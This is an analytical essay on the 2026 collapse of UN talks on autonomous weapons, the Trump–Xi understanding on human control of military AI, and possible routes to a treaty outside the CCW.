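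States therefore left without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 working out an "instrument", and governments will decide only at the end whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. That decision will again require consensus, so Russia and the United States each keep a veto.

The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, defended the result. He told AFP that the next two years should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which states could regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate states adopted "watered-down".

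Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots used the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This slightly overstates the support, because Jurist describes the count as covering states that support negotiating such an instrument or are open to it, and a state that is open to negotiations may be far from signing. But opposition is concentrated among countries that take a close interest in the weapons. Of the 26 countries that spoke most at the March 2026 session, Automated Decision Research classed 13 as supporters of a binding treaty, 8 as non-supporters and 5 as undeclared.

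Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a digest of the *Guardian*'s reporting, says that China, Iran and Ukraine expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were reluctant to accept one. China would give up little by supporting a protocol, because its definition of autonomous weapons would ban so little. Even so, its willingness to negotiate doesn't fit the claim that the United States and China both refuse to disarm for fear of each other.

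Accounts differ on how much blame the Americans deserve. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was filibustering while the US delegates looked for a compromise. Løvold thinks that both countries gradually weakened the text and got what they wanted. These accounts are compatible, since a delegation can look for consensus on a weak text. Even an American government that badly wanted a treaty could not have overcome Russia's veto that night, but it could have left Russia more isolated and brought some of its own allies with it.

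### The understanding between Trump and Xi

The same week, Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding on military AI at their meeting in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

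The US and Chinese governments both describe themselves as competing in AI, yet in 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This suggests that rivals can accept limits when both fear the same accident, and that talk of a race does not rule out restraint.

But the understanding would achieve little of what a ban would. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would operate. Bessent spoke of "SI", the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence, and said it must not act alone in "major military actions". That wording would not cover a $500 drone that picks out and kills one soldier by his body heat, because the drone is not superintelligent and the killing is not a major military action. Here, at least, the language of AGI may be drawing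 attention away from autonomous weapons.

The understanding may also have given Washington an alternative to a treaty. Bot Mutiny reports that American diplomats in Geneva mentioned the talks between the two presidents but remained reluctant to accept binding rules. A private understanding between two leaders creates no duties that another country could enforce, and it does not restrict Russia's use of drones.

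### Could a treaty outside the CCW work?

Løvold concludes that governments serious about the problem will have to go elsewhere. They have three main options.

States seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons could use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol. Enough parties are now ready to negotiate to form that majority. However, the convention requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original treaty, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia could argue that it still had a veto.

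The General Assembly is more promising because it decides by voting. The closest precedent is the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the final text. Supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. China and Russia abstained, and China joined the treaty in 2020.

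Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could try something similar. They could work from the earlier drafts that the 76 states had endorsed, rather than the text that the United States and Russia weakened in September 2026. But those drafts were only elements of an instrument, and somebody would still have to turn them into a treaty. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, says states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

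A group of willing governments could also hold its own conference, as Canada and Norway did for landmines and cluster munitions. This would produce the strongest treaty, since only supporters would attend, but that treaty would probably have the fewest members with large armies.

The new CCW mandate makes all three routes harder for now, because a government that doesn't want to offend Washington can say it is waiting for the expert group to finish in 2028. Campaigners will have to persuade such governments that two more years of talks will end in another veto.

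A treaty without the major powers could still save lives in wars between smaller states, since most countries that buy armed drones are not great powers. Members could refuse to make, sell or host the banned weapons. They would also have to decide what their soldiers may do alongside American forces that use those weapons. If Germany or Japan joined, the Pentagon would have a practical reason to keep certain weapons out of joint operations. But both countries were among those reluctant to accept binding rules in November 2026.

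Autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatize than landmines were. A photograph of a mine and the person it maimed was enough to make the case against mines. The wreck of a drone usually won't show whether a pilot or a program chose the target, so an army accused of breaking the norm could deny it. Investigators might recover the software, or a defector might explain how the weapon worked, but campaigners would often lack the proof they need to shame a government.

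The treaty could not directly stop American, Chinese and Russian automated forces from fighting each other, where the danger of escalation is greatest, because none of the three countries would be a member. Governments could pursue both a weaker agreement that bound these countries, which might reduce that danger more, and a stronger one without them, which might do more for civilians elsewhere.

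### Could the United States stay ahead and accept a ban?

Most of the strategy for keeping the US ahead of China in AI is compatible with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A country can restrict chip exports, build data centres and guard its laboratories without letting a drone choose whom to kill. Most other military uses of AI would stay legal under such a ban.

Even a war over Taiwan, the one the Pentagon worries about most, would depend less on drones that hunt individuals than one might expect. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, described a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with unmanned systems if China invaded. Their main targets would be ships and aircraft. The treaty that Stop Killer Robots wants would allow such systems under meaningful human control. In the game, being the only side with drones that hunt individuals might be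 worth much less than 5 in a war at sea.

The advantage would be larger on land. If Chinese troops got ashore, swarms that could find and kill soldiers without a radio link might matter a great deal to either side. A general would also worry that China could, within a few weeks, retrain an anti-ship drone to attack people. Both are reasons to want inspections and good defences, and a cautious government might treat them as reasons not to sign a ban.

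The conflict is sharpest for people who, like Amodei, want military superiority and think national defence may one day depend on fully autonomous weapons. They can refuse to supply such weapons today, as Anthropic did, but would struggle to accept a permanent ban. But someone who supports a US lead mainly to gain time to make superintelligence safe does not need weapons that hunt people for that strategy, and so could back the treaty.

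### How strong is the case?

Officials use rivalry with China to justify spending on autonomous systems, and at least one influential American commission cited distrust of China and Russia when it rejected a ban. But the United States opposed a treaty before the race framing became popular, and the evidence shows that Russia would have blocked a mandate in November 2026 whatever the United States did.

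Race talk probably makes it politically riskier for an American politician to support a treaty, though this is harder to demonstrate. A senator who proposed one would have to answer the charge of helping China, much as the sponsors of California's safety bill did. The same pressure may reach allies such as Japan and South Korea, which rely on American protection.

The stronger claim, that a ban would be achievable if people stopped talking about a race, is plausible but unproven. It holds only if both governments prefer mutual restraint and are close to trusting each other, and neither has published anything that would show whether this is so. If the Pentagon would rather be the only military with these weapons than have no military possess them, calmer language won't change that preference.

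The claim about attention is the weakest of the four. The best evidence for it is the wording of one informal understanding between two presidents, and the number of supportive governments has kept growing despite fear of AGI.

The clearest evidence yet for choosing between these explanations would come if Russia dropped its objections before 2028 and the United States alone blocked a binding protocol. American officials would then have to give their own reasons, and it would become much clearer how much of a reason China was.
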